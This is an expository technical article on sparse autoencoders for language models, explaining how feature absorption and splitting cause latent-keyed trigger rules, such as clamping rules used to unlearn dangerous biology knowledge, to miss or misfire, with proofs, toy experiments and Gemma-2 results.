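# How feature absorption and splitting make sparse autoencoder triggers miss or misfire

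## How a rule keyed to one feature works

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity down into many simpler components, called features. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular bridge, a kind of programming error, or words that begin with a given letter. Several groups have used features as triggers. Software monitors a feature while the model processes text and changes the model's internal state when the feature becomes active, for example to keep the model from drawing on knowledge about biological weapons. Such a rule can miss text that contains the intended concept and can activate on text that does not. Two of the main causes are absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some text, and splitting, in which several features each cover part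 of one concept.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents each token with a vector called its activation, a list of numbers that typically has a few thousand entries. Most of the work discussed here uses activations from the residual stream, which is the running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers.

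Single entries in the list seldom mean anything on their own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, bases its method on two hypotheses about how models represent concepts. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more of the concept it contains. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more concepts than the list has entries, because a space of several thousand dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. Since the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the concepts interfere with each other somewhat. Templeton and colleagues say they are fairly persuaded of this picture but acknowledge that it has been little tested, and they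 think it plausible that some concepts occupy more than one dimension.

If concepts are directions, and only a few concepts are present at any one token, then it should be possible to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder attempts this without labels. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$, nearly all of them zero:

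$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i \cdot x + b_i\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned vector, $b_i$ a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative values by zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$, plus a constant vector $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these parameters to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over the sample:

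$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the strength of each active unit, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching every $d_i$ to match, without changing the reconstruction. Variants differ mainly in the second term. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) leaves out the length factor, while Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, penalise only the number of active units.

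The width of a trained autoencoder, or dictionary, is its number of units, and its L0 is the average number of units active on one input. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. In each, fewer than 300 units were active per token on average, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The difference between an activation and its reconstruction, $\varepsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error.

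### A latent is not a concept

Nothing in the loss refers to bridges, code or letters, so training produces whatever units reconstruct activations with a low loss, and people attach meanings to them afterwards. A latent is one unit of the autoencoder, with its vector $w_i$ and its direction $d_i$, and a concept is the human-understandable property that someone takes the latent to represent. Researchers usually match the two by collecting the texts on which the latent is most active and describing what those texts have in common. They now mostly have another language model write the description.

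That procedure relies on the activations that best fit a latent's label. Templeton and colleagues found that essentially all of the strongest activations of a latent they labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were also on other monuments, similar bridges and tourist attractions. They had Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand activations of each of four hand-picked latents against the proposed label, and high activations fitted the labels well. They could not rigorously measure how reliably a latent becomes active on text that matches its label, partly because, they suggest, a latent may represent something narrower than its label implies.

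In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) chose a concept with a clear right answer, the first letter of a word. One latent in a dictionary for Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B appears to detect words starting with S, but it does not activate on "short" because a separate latent for that word has absorbed the starts-with-S feature.

A single latent's encoder and decoder vectors can also differ, because training does not force them to match. The encoder vector $w_i$ and the constant $b_i$ determine when latent $i$ is active, and the decoder vector $d_i$ determines what it then contributes to the rebuilt activation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as discriminative and the decoder as generative. It treats a sparse autoencoder as a collection of linear probes (simple classifiers that read a concept off an activation) trained without labels. In *AXBENCH*,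 a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use a latent's encoder vector to detect a concept and its decoder vector to steer the model towards it.

### The rule

A trigger rule needs four ingredients: a trigger latent $j$, a threshold $t$, a target latent $m$ and a value $c$. At each token the software encodes the activation and checks whether $f_j(x) > t$. If not, the activation passes on untouched. If so, the software sets $f_m$ to $c$, decodes the altered list, adds back the reconstruction error and hands the result to the next layer. Setting a latent to a fixed value in this way is called clamping. Because the decoder is a plain sum, most of the terms cancel, and the whole procedure reduces to

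$$x' = \begin{cases} x + \left(c - f_m(x)\right) d_m & \text{if } f_j(x) > t \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule uses the trigger latent's encoder only to test the condition and the target latent's decoder direction only to make the change, which starts from the value $f_m(x)$ given by the target's encoder. The reduced form also shows why the procedure should include the error term. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a steering method that passes on only the altered reconstruction. Each time it fired, a conditional rule built that way would discard everything the dictionary had failed to capture.

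This clamping procedure comes from Templeton and colleagues, who applied it at every token of every input. The trigger rule applies it only when a condition is met. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a latent outside its natural range to see an interesting effect, and they tried values from minus ten to plus ten times its observed maximum. The encoder never produces negative values, but clamping to one is still valid because it subtracts a multiple of the latent's direction.

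In the simplest version, $j$ and $m$ are the same latent. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) call their version Clamp Prime in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. They select latents that are frequently active on texts about dangerous biology and rarely on harmless biology, and clamp each to a large negative value, $-300$ in their best configuration, when it becomes active. With $c = 0$, a same-latent rule would only delete the latent's contribution, so the condition would make no difference, because an inactive latent contributes nothing. With $c = -300$, the condition determines when the model is pushed hard along the latent's direction, so an erroneous firing pushes it when the text gives no reason to.

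The latent that triggers the rule may also differ from the one the rule changes. In the same paper's Refusal Clamp, when any of the selected biology latents exceeds the threshold, the software clamps one other latent, which an automatic labelling system had associated with refusing requests. This lets researchers choose the detector and the intervention separately, but it also makes the result depend on two labels instead of one. The best configuration sets the refusal latent to minus 500, which appears to push the model away from the refusal direction, so the label is a poor guide to why the method works.

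Khoriaty and colleagues set the threshold slightly above zero (0.05 in the best Refusal Clamp) because they found that latents were rarely at exactly zero, and they suspected that a zero threshold caused false alarms. That finding is strange, since most latents in a sparse dictionary should be at exactly zero on most tokens. The Golden Gate example better justifies a threshold above zero, because weak activations there matched the label less well than strong ones.

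### Good detectors are rarely good levers

Using one latent to both detect and control a concept assumes that a latent that responds to the concept will also control it. Arad and colleagues tested something close to this assumption on 100 randomly chosen latents from each layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. They projected each latent's decoder direction directly onto the model's vocabulary, a technique called the logit lens, and listed the top 20 tokens. They then computed two scores for each latent.

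The input score is the share of the most activating tokens, in texts that strongly activate the latent, that also appear on the list of 20. The output score measures how much the highest-ranked token on the list gains when the latent is raised by ten times the strongest activation present, using the neutral prompt "In my experience,". It is the increase in $(1 - r/|V|)\,p$, where $r$ is that token's rank in a vocabulary of size $|V|$ and $p$ is its probability.

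Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. One latent in layer 8, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". Steering with a layer 22 latent that had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 produced fluent sentences about hair. The few latents that scored high on both tended to promote words that commonly accompany the concept rather than the concept itself. For example, raising a latent for "contact" yielded "lenses".

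Selecting latents by output score improved steering. The headline two- to threefold gain on the AxBench benchmark is relative to the scores that Wu and colleagues had published. Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run scored higher than those. Compared with that run, the strictest filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (about 1.9-fold) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 1.2-fold).

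Other results support this. Wu and colleagues used labelled examples, rather than published labels, to pick the latent that best detected each concept. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157 on a scale of 0 to 2. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active each latent was and how much the output changed when they removed it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) starts from the same mismatch between a latent's activity and its influence on the output, and argues for judging steering by its downstream effects.

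The finding supports using separate latents for $j$ and $m$ in trigger rules, but it does not establish that latents with high input scores make reliable triggers. The input score uses only the strongest activations, so it cannot show when a latent should have been active but was not. It also depends on a match with the decoder's favoured tokens, so a latent that detected an abstract topic perfectly could score zero. The evidence comes from one model family and one dictionary width.

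### Missed and spurious triggers

A trigger rule can go wrong in two ways before the intervention has any effect at all. A missed trigger occurs when the concept is present and the rule does not fire. A spurious trigger occurs when the rule fires and the concept is absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule runs over 10,000 tokens of which 100 contain the concept:

| | Rule fires | Rule does not fire |
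|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 80 | 20 (missed) |
| Concept absent | 495 (spurious) | 9,405 |

Recall is the share of concept tokens on which the rule fires, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of firings on which the concept is present, 80 out of 575, or 14 per cent. Precision is low mostly because the concept is rare. On a test set of 100 tokens with the concept and 100 without, the same rule with the same error rates would fire correctly 80 times and wrongly 5 times, for a precision of 94 per cent. A balanced test set therefore overstates how precise a rule will be on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues guard against this by reporting results at both 50 per cent and about 1 per cent positive examples. They measure F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and sparse autoencoder latents scored poorly in both settings.

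Raising the threshold normally increases precision and lowers recall. The balance also depends on the dictionary. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter tests, latents from dictionaries with low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those from dictionaries with high L0 tended to have the reverse. None of the latents matched a linear probe trained on labelled examples.

All these counts presuppose a unit, and the table used tokens. Muhamed and colleagues decide once per prompt instead. They compute the share of tokens on which at least one latent from a selected set $S$ is active,

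$$\rho = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, j \in S : f_j(x_k) > 0\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_k$ the activation at token $k$. If $\rho$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the software clamps the selected latents at every token of the prompt; otherwise it clamps none. They set $\tau$ at the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on harmless text, which fixes the rate of spurious triggers on that text at about 5 per cent of inputs. A missed trigger is now a whole prompt that falls below $\tau$, even if the latents were active on some of its tokens. A single dangerous sentence in a long and otherwise innocent document might be missed in exactly this way.

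A per-token rule can also be graded per prompt, with a prompt counted as caught if the rule fires anywhere in it. This makes recall look better and false alarms look worse. If firings are independent, a rule that catches 60 per cent of concept tokens will fire at least once in 99 per cent of prompts that contain five of them, and a rule that fires wrongly on one token in a thousand will fire somewhere in 39 per cent of harmless prompts of 500 tokens. Real firings cluster, so the actual figures would be less extreme. Per-prompt recall also overstates the rule's effect, because the rule intervenes only where it fires and leaves the other concept tokens in the prompt unchanged.

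Benchmark designers have to make the same choice when they combine token scores into a single result for a passage. Wu and colleagues describe their pooling as a maximum in one part of their paper and as a mean in another. Taking the maximum can flag a passage because of one stray activation, while taking the mean can dilute a brief but real mention so much that the passage isn't flagged.

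## How a specific feature silences a general one

A rule keyed to the latent for "starts with S" misses the word "short", and lowering the threshold does not help, because the latent's activation there is exactly zero. "Short" is a child concept of "starts with S", meaning that it never occurs without its parent, though the parent often occurs without it. In absorption, the child's latent takes over the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stops firing on inputs that contain the child. Chanin and colleagues trace this to the pressure for sparsity in training. A dictionary with a separate latent for each concept must activate two latents to represent "short". If the latent for "short" also supplies the starts-with-S direction, one latent is enough, and the sparsity penalty is smaller.

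### Why training favours absorption

The proof that absorption lowers the training loss uses the smallest possible case. Let $u$ be the parent's direction and $v$ the child's, both of length 1 and at right angles. The child never occurs without the parent, so an activation $x$ is $0$ (neither concept), $u$ (the parent alone) or $u + v$ (both). The parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and with the child with probability $p_{11}$.

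The dictionary has two latents and no constants. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of such dictionaries, indexed by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_1 = u - \delta v, \quad d_1 = u, \qquad\qquad w_2 = v, \quad d_2 = v + \delta u$$

At $\delta = 0$, each latent's encoder and decoder vectors both equal the direction of one concept, as people usually assume when they label a latent. As $\delta$ increases, the parent's encoder subtracts more of the child's direction, and the child's decoder adds more of the parent's direction.

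Neither change affects the reconstruction. When the parent occurs alone, the first latent's activation is $(u - \delta v) \cdot u = 1$ and the second's is $v \cdot u = 0$, so the decoder returns $u$. When both concepts occur, the activations are

$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\left((u - \delta v) \cdot (u + v)\right) = 1 - \delta, \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(v \cdot (u + v)\right) = 1$$

and the decoder returns

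$$\hat{x} = (1 - \delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$$

Whatever part of the parent's direction the first latent no longer supplies, the second supplies instead. The reconstruction error is zero for every $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes these dictionaries. The activations add up to 1 when the parent occurs alone and to $2 - \delta$ when both occur. Leaving out the weight $\lambda$, the average penalty is

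$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls at the constant rate $p_{11}$ as $\delta$ increases and is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the parent's latent is exactly zero on $u + v$. Any child with its own latent allows this reduction, however rare the child is.

The argument depends on the strict hierarchy, in which the child never occurs without the parent. If the child sometimes occurred alone, the decoder would return $v + \delta u$ on the input $v$, with a squared error of $\delta^2$. Because that input never occurs, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without adding reconstruction error.

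There is one loophole to check. The penalty in the proof ignores the length of the decoder vectors, and in this family the child's decoder vector stretches from length 1 to $\sqrt{2}$, so some of the saving might come from the stretch. Holding every decoder vector at length 1 removes that possibility, and so does multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder vector, as the loss of Templeton and colleagues does. Either way, the penalty on an input with both concepts becomes

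$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

Its slope, $-1 + \delta / \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, is negative for every $\delta$, so absorption still pays, though by less:

| $\delta$ | Parent's latent on $u + v$ | Penalty on $u + v$, as in the proof | Penalty on $u + v$, unit-length decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

A penalty on the number of active latents, by contrast, stays the same until $\delta$ reaches 1, when the count on $u + v$ drops from two to one.

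*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that the proof compares dictionaries only within a single hand-built family, with perpendicular concepts of equal strength, no constants, and decoder vectors of unequal length. The proof therefore does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

Part of that gap is easy to close when the two concepts occur in isolation. The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, so any dictionary that has no decoder constant and reconstructs $x$ exactly has a length-weighted penalty of at least $\lVert x \rVert$. This minimum is 1 for $u$ and $\sqrt{2}$ for $u + v$. Full absorption attains both, so no such dictionary, of any width, has a lower penalty on these inputs. The argument fails when other concepts occur alongside these two, because attaining the minimum would then require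 a dedicated latent for every combination. Experiments are needed to determine what training does in that case.

### How much of the concept a rule misses

At full absorption, a rule that reads the parent's latent fires only when the parent occurs without the child. Its recall is

$$\frac{p_{10}}{p_{10} + p_{11}} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{child})}{P(\text{parent})}$$

Suppose that 2,500 of 10,000 inputs contain the parent, and 500 of those also contain the child. The rule fires on the remaining 2,000, so its recall is 80 per cent. In this idealised case its precision is 100 per cent, so someone who reviewed every firing would find no errors.

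The rule catches every input with the parent except those that also contain the child. A recall of 80 per cent usually suggests roughly random misses, which would give the rule more chances to fire when a mention is repeated. But a prompt that mentions the child five times, and the parent in no other form, never triggers it. The measured recall also depends heavily on the test set, and would fall to 50 per cent if half of the test inputs with the parent also contained the child, and to zero if all of them did.

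Several children can each have an absorbing latent of their own. The rule then misses every input that contains at least one of them:

$$\text{recall} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{at least one absorbed child})}{P(\text{parent})}$$

For first letters, the child features mostly represent single words, and one token cannot be two words, so their frequencies add up. Ten absorbed words, each appearing on 1 per cent of inputs, would reduce the recall of the rule above to 60 per cent. Fifty absorbed words at 0.2 per cent each would have the same effect, but each would be much harder to notice.

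A general feature can have many absorbers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 36 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on the first-letter task. In one dictionary, with about 65,000 latents, they counted about 79 absorbing latents per letter, and it took 26 of these to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Correcting only the largest absorber in such a dictionary would recover few of those tokens.

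If an input contains two fully absorbed children, $v$ and $v'$, both of their latents supply the parent's direction, $u$. The decoder then returns $2u + v + v'$, which contains the parent twice and has a squared error of 1. Full absorption therefore avoids this error only when the children never occur together. Different words cannot occupy the same token, but two subtopics of a broad topic may well be present at one, so results about spelling may not carry over to rules about subject matter.

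### Toy dictionaries with known concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so it is hard to say what a dictionary should learn from one. Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem by building data from four known concepts. Each concept was a random direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, perpendicular to the other three. The first was present in 25 per cent of inputs and each of the others in 5 per cent, always at strength 1. Each input was the sum of the directions present. They trained a dictionary with four latents on 100 million of these inputs, using the usual penalty on activation strength.

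When the four concepts occurred independently, the dictionary recovered them perfectly, with each latent's encoder and decoder vectors matching one concept. The experimenters then let the second concept occur only when the first was present, while keeping the second's overall frequency at 5 per cent. In the new dictionary, the first concept's latent still had the correct decoder direction, but it fired only when the first concept was present without the second. The second concept's latent fired at the right times, but its decoder vector was now a mixture of both concepts' directions. The latents for the other two concepts were as good as before.

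Ordinary training produced this solution, which is the $\delta = 1$ case in the proof. The frequencies match those in the worked example, so a rule based on the first latent would miss a fifth of the occurrences of that latent's concept.

The comparison also rules out several other explanations. The dictionary had enough latents, one for each concept. The child was no rarer in the second run than in the first. The concepts could not have interfered with each other, because four perpendicular directions fit easily into 50 dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that absorption arises here without any superposition, so it comes from the dictionary's training objective and not from crowding in the model.

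The toy data are much simpler than a language model's activations, where a concept's strength varies and few hierarchies are strict. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength vary or made the hierarchy less strict, the parent's latent often weakened instead of switching off completely.

Many recent dictionaries have no penalty on activation strength. A BatchTopK autoencoder, for example, takes a batch of $B$ inputs, keeps the $kB$ largest activations across the batch and sets the rest to zero. Each input therefore has $k$ active latents on average, and training minimises the reconstruction error alone. The experiment with this design used 12 perpendicular concepts. The parent was present on 40 per cent of inputs, the child on 60 per cent of those, and the other ten concepts on 15 per cent of inputs each, independently. With $k = 2$, the dictionary again showed clear absorption.

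The frequencies explain why. The average number of concepts present on an input is

$$0.40 + 0.24 + 10 \times 0.15 = 2.14$$

which slightly exceeds the budget of 2. A dictionary with one latent per concept would therefore have to leave some concepts out of its reconstructions. Absorption saves one latent on the 24 per cent of inputs that contain both parent and child, and this reduces the average to 1.90, which fits. The dictionary gains accuracy where the earlier one gained a lower penalty. (The caption of one figure gives $k$ as 12, but a budget of 12 for 12 concepts would remove any reason to absorb, so 2 is almost certainly the right value.) If the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present, a rule reading it would have a recall of only 40 per cent.

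### The word "short"

The clearest case in a real model comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to supply, and examined the activation at the new word's token. In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 had an F1 of 0.81 for detecting words that start with S.

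In one sample prompt made up of such words, latent 6510 was active on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", was active there instead. The information about the S was still present, since a linear probe could detect it at that token and the model could spell the word.

Latent 1085's decoder direction suggests that the latent supplies the letter as well as the word. The cosine similarity between that direction and the probe's direction for S is 0.12, where 1 would mean that they coincide and 0 that they are perpendicular. This is only about a fifth of the value for latent 6510, but latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 typically is on the words it detects. Assuming decoder vectors of equal length, the amount that a latent adds along the probe's direction is proportional to its activation multiplied by the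 cosine similarity, so the two latents add about the same amount of "starts with S".

In the proof, the absorbing latent's decoder vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's direction. The real value is much lower, presumably because the latent for "short" has to represent everything the model encodes about that word, and the first letter is a small part of that. Chanin and colleagues report that most of the absorbing latents they detected had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15. Someone who chose a trigger by ranking latents by their alignment with the concept would see latent 6510 stand out and have little reason to look at latent 1085.

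The researchers also tested whether the model uses the direction, since alignment alone does not prove that it does. They defined the model's preference for the correct letter as its logit (the raw score from which the model computes a probability) minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. At the token "short", they set one latent at a time to zero, kept the reconstruction error in place, and measured how far this preference fell. Removing latent 1085 lowered it by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. A drop of 6 makes the odds of S over a typical other letter about 400 times smaller.

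Losing the word's identity could explain that result, because a model without it could not be expected to name the word's first letter, whether or not the latent contains a separate direction for the letter. For the second test, the researchers removed the component along the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation. This removed everything else the latent contributes, and the large effect disappeared. The letter component, about 12 per cent of the vector's length, accounts for the effect of removing the whole latent.

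Together, the two tests make a strong case for a narrow claim. Shi and colleagues read them as support for absorption by one latent in one dictionary. The tests do not show that absorption causes all of latent 6510's errors, since an F1 of 0.81 reflects false alarms and misses of every kind.

### Absorbers that are not strict children

A second S latent, from a different dictionary, shows how much one absorber can lower recall. In Zhang and colleagues' dictionary of about 4,000 latents with an L0 of 40, latent 3477 was the best match for the letter. It had a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76, and it missed 682 of the test tokens starting with s. Zhang and colleagues classed 486 of these misses as absorbed, including 306 by latent 2108 alone, which responds to the letters "st" in tokens such as "stasis" and "STOR". If latent 3477 had fired on those 306 tokens, its recall would have been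 about 0.87.

They counted a token as absorbed if another latent supplied at least 40 per cent of the activation's component along the probe direction. They did not ablate anything, so these figures show how the dictionary represents the letter but not whether the model uses that part of the representation.

Latent 2108 also departs from the proof in an important way. Only 56 per cent of the 4,379 tokens on which it fires start with s. The others contain "st" further on, as "isStatic" and "RestController" do. Zhang and colleagues then checked all 7,067 absorbing latents in the 31 dictionaries that had any, counting a latent as contained in its parent if the parent's latent was also active on at least 70 per cent of its tokens. None of the 7,067 met this standard, and about half of their tokens did not start with the letter at all. (An absorbed token is by definition one on which the parent's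 latent does not fire, so some shortfall was inevitable. The tokens that start with other letters are the stronger evidence.)

They conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, in which the dictionary uses the more specific one on the tokens they share. This weakens the proof as a description of real dictionaries, because the proof allows absorption without reconstruction error only when the more specific concept never occurs without the general one. On the listed tokens, latent 2108 supplied between 1.1 and 2.1 times as much of the S direction as the activation contained. Other parts of the reconstruction must offset the excess, or it remains as error. Because the two concepts only need to overlap, someone designing a trigger can't find every absorber by listing subtypes of the general one. Nobody listing kinds of words that start with S would think of "RestController", for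 example.

The term "absorption" is also used for the opposite problem. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a dictionary that represents apples, bananas and pears with one shared direction for fruit instead of separate latents. A rule about fruit would work there, but a rule about pears would have no latent to read. Figures for the two phenomena are not comparable.

### Encoder and decoder under absorption

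Absorption changes one half of each latent and leaves the other half intact:

| | Encoder: when the latent fires | Decoder: what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | Parent present, child absent | Parent |
| Child's latent | Child present | Child and parent |

This is why the usual inspection does not reveal the problem. The parent latent's decoder vector points in exactly the right direction, and its strongest activations are all examples of the concept. The child's latent fires only on the child, so its label is also correct but incomplete. The parent's missing cases appear in neither set of examples.

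Chanin and colleagues suggest using the mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors to detect absorption, with the caveat that the two may differ for other reasons. At full absorption in the proof, the cosine similarity between these vectors falls from 1 to 0.71 for both the parent and the child latent. A dictionary that used the same vector for encoding and decoding could not have this mismatch, so tied weights are one possible fix.

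The subtraction is not always as plain in real dictionaries as in toy ones. In the proof, the parent's encoder vector points partly away from the child's, with a cosine similarity of $-0.71$ at full absorption. Zhang and colleagues found that the encoder vectors of letter latents were nearly perpendicular to those of more specific latents. Subtraction could still be happening there, because a parent's encoder that subtracted 79 perpendicular children equally would have a cosine similarity of $-1/\sqrt{80}$, or about $-0.11$, with each, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Dictionaries that keep only the $k$ strongest latents can also silence the parent without any subtraction, because other latents outrank it.

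### Two failures in one rule

The first effect of absorption on a trigger rule is that its condition is false when it should be true. The parent latent's activation is zero on the absorbed inputs, so no threshold at or above zero separates them from inputs unrelated to the concept. A rule keyed to the child latent does not have this problem, since the child's encoder is intact. Absorption therefore mainly affects rules about general concepts, which a designer needs if one rule is to cover a whole subject. Chanin and colleagues raise this concern about latents meant to track bias or deception, though their evidence concerns spelling.

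The second effect would remain even with a perfect detector. Suppose a linear probe triggers the rule on every input containing the parent, and the rule then sets the parent's latent to zero to remove the concept. This works when the parent occurs alone, but when the child is present, the parent's latent is already zero, so the rule changes nothing and the child's latent still supplies the parent's direction.

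Clamping to a negative value does change the activation, but no single value is right for both kinds of input. With the formula for clamping and full absorption, the results are:

| Input | Parent's latent set to $0$ | Parent's latent set to $-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone, $u$ | $0$ (removed) | $-u$ (reversed) |
| Parent and child, $u + v$ | $u + v$ (unchanged) | $v$ (removed) |

Setting the parent's latent to a value negative enough to remove the concept from the absorbed inputs pushes the other inputs past zero and into the opposite direction. Setting the child's latent to zero on $u + v$ instead removes both concepts, just as removing the latent for "short" also removed the model's preference for the letter S. A rule meant to suppress one specific topic could therefore delete general information that the model needs for something else.

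Chanin and colleagues ran an editing experiment that bears on the second effect. For each word, they set the latent for its true first letter to zero and raised the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its average activation on words starting with that letter. With the best dictionaries, at layers 7 to 9, the edit shifted a substantial part of the model's prediction to the new letter on average, but the prediction changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this variation, because zeroing a latent has no effect on a word for which it is already inactive. The researchers did not report whether the words that did not change were the absorbed ones, so the result only suggests a link to absorption.

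## Weak firing, thresholds and competition between latents

Absorption often leaves the parent's latent active but weak. Whether a trigger rule then fires depends on its own threshold, any threshold built into the dictionary and, in some dictionaries, how strongly other latents respond to the same token.

### Partial absorption

In the toy experiment that produced complete absorption, every concept had a strength of exactly 1. Chanin and colleagues repeated it with a parent whose strength varied around 1, with a variance of 0.1, and recorded these activations:

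| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption. The parent feature is equally strong in the first two rows, but its latent's activation falls by more than three quarters when the child feature is present.

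The family of dictionaries from the absorption proof accounts for these numbers. If the parent has strength $s$, the input with both concepts is $su + v$, and the activation of the parent's latent is

$$f_1 = \max(0,\; s - \delta)$$

With $\delta = 0.78$, this gives 0.22, 0.12 and 0. The child's latent provides a separate check on $\delta$. If decoder vectors have length 1, a latent that is active at 1.27 and contributes 1 in the child's direction must also contribute $\sqrt{1.27^2 - 1} = 0.78$ in the parent's direction.

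The child's latent adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so it contributes about 0.78 of the parent direction however strong the parent is. Chanin and colleagues explain the weak activation of the parent's latent as a correction that makes up the difference. Even with this correction, the sparsity penalty is lower than for a dictionary with a separate latent for each concept, because the two activations in the second row add up to 1.49 rather than 2.

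The correction works in only one direction, because activations cannot be negative. When the parent's strength is 0.75, the child's latent supplies slightly too much of it, and the excess remains as reconstruction error. This limits how far absorption goes. A larger $\delta$ reduces the sparsity penalty on inputs where $s > \delta$ but adds an error of $(\delta - s)^2$ where $s < \delta$. With the penalty used in the proof, the two effects balance when

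$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; \delta - s)\right] = \lambda\, P(s > \delta)$$

where the average and the probability cover inputs that contain both concepts. If $s$ is always 1, the left side is zero for every $\delta$ up to 1, so nothing stops absorption before it is complete. If $s$ varies, $\delta$ settles lower, and a heavier sparsity penalty pushes it up. Suppose that strengths are spread evenly between 0.75 and 1.25. With $\lambda = 0.01$, $\delta$ is about 0.82, and the parent's latent is silent on 13 per cent of the inputs that contain the child. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\delta$ is about 0.93, and the share is 36 per cent. On the remaining inputs, the latent is active but weak.

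A hierarchy with exceptions also leads to partial absorption. In another run, Chanin and colleagues kept all strengths at 1 but let the child occur without the parent 5 per cent of the time. The parent's latent activated at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when the child was also present. When the child occurred alone, the parent's latent stayed at zero, but the child's latent would still have added about 0.3 of the parent's direction to the reconstruction, again assuming decoder vectors of length 1.

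That error holds absorption back. If $p_{01}$ is the probability that the child occurs alone, the loss in the proof's family is lowest at

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\, p_{01}}$$

or at 1 if this value is larger. The ratio $p_{11}/p_{01}$ was 19 in the experiment. If the child occurred alone only 0.5 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 199, which at the same $\lambda$ would be enough for full absorption. A few exceptions to a hierarchy therefore offer little protection.

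Partial absorption also occurs outside toy data. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, extended Chanin and colleagues' measure of absorption to include partial absorption after manual inspection revealed cases that the original measure missed.

### The rule's own threshold

A rule with threshold $t$ fires on an input with both concepts only if $s - \delta > t$, or equivalently

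$$s > t + \delta$$

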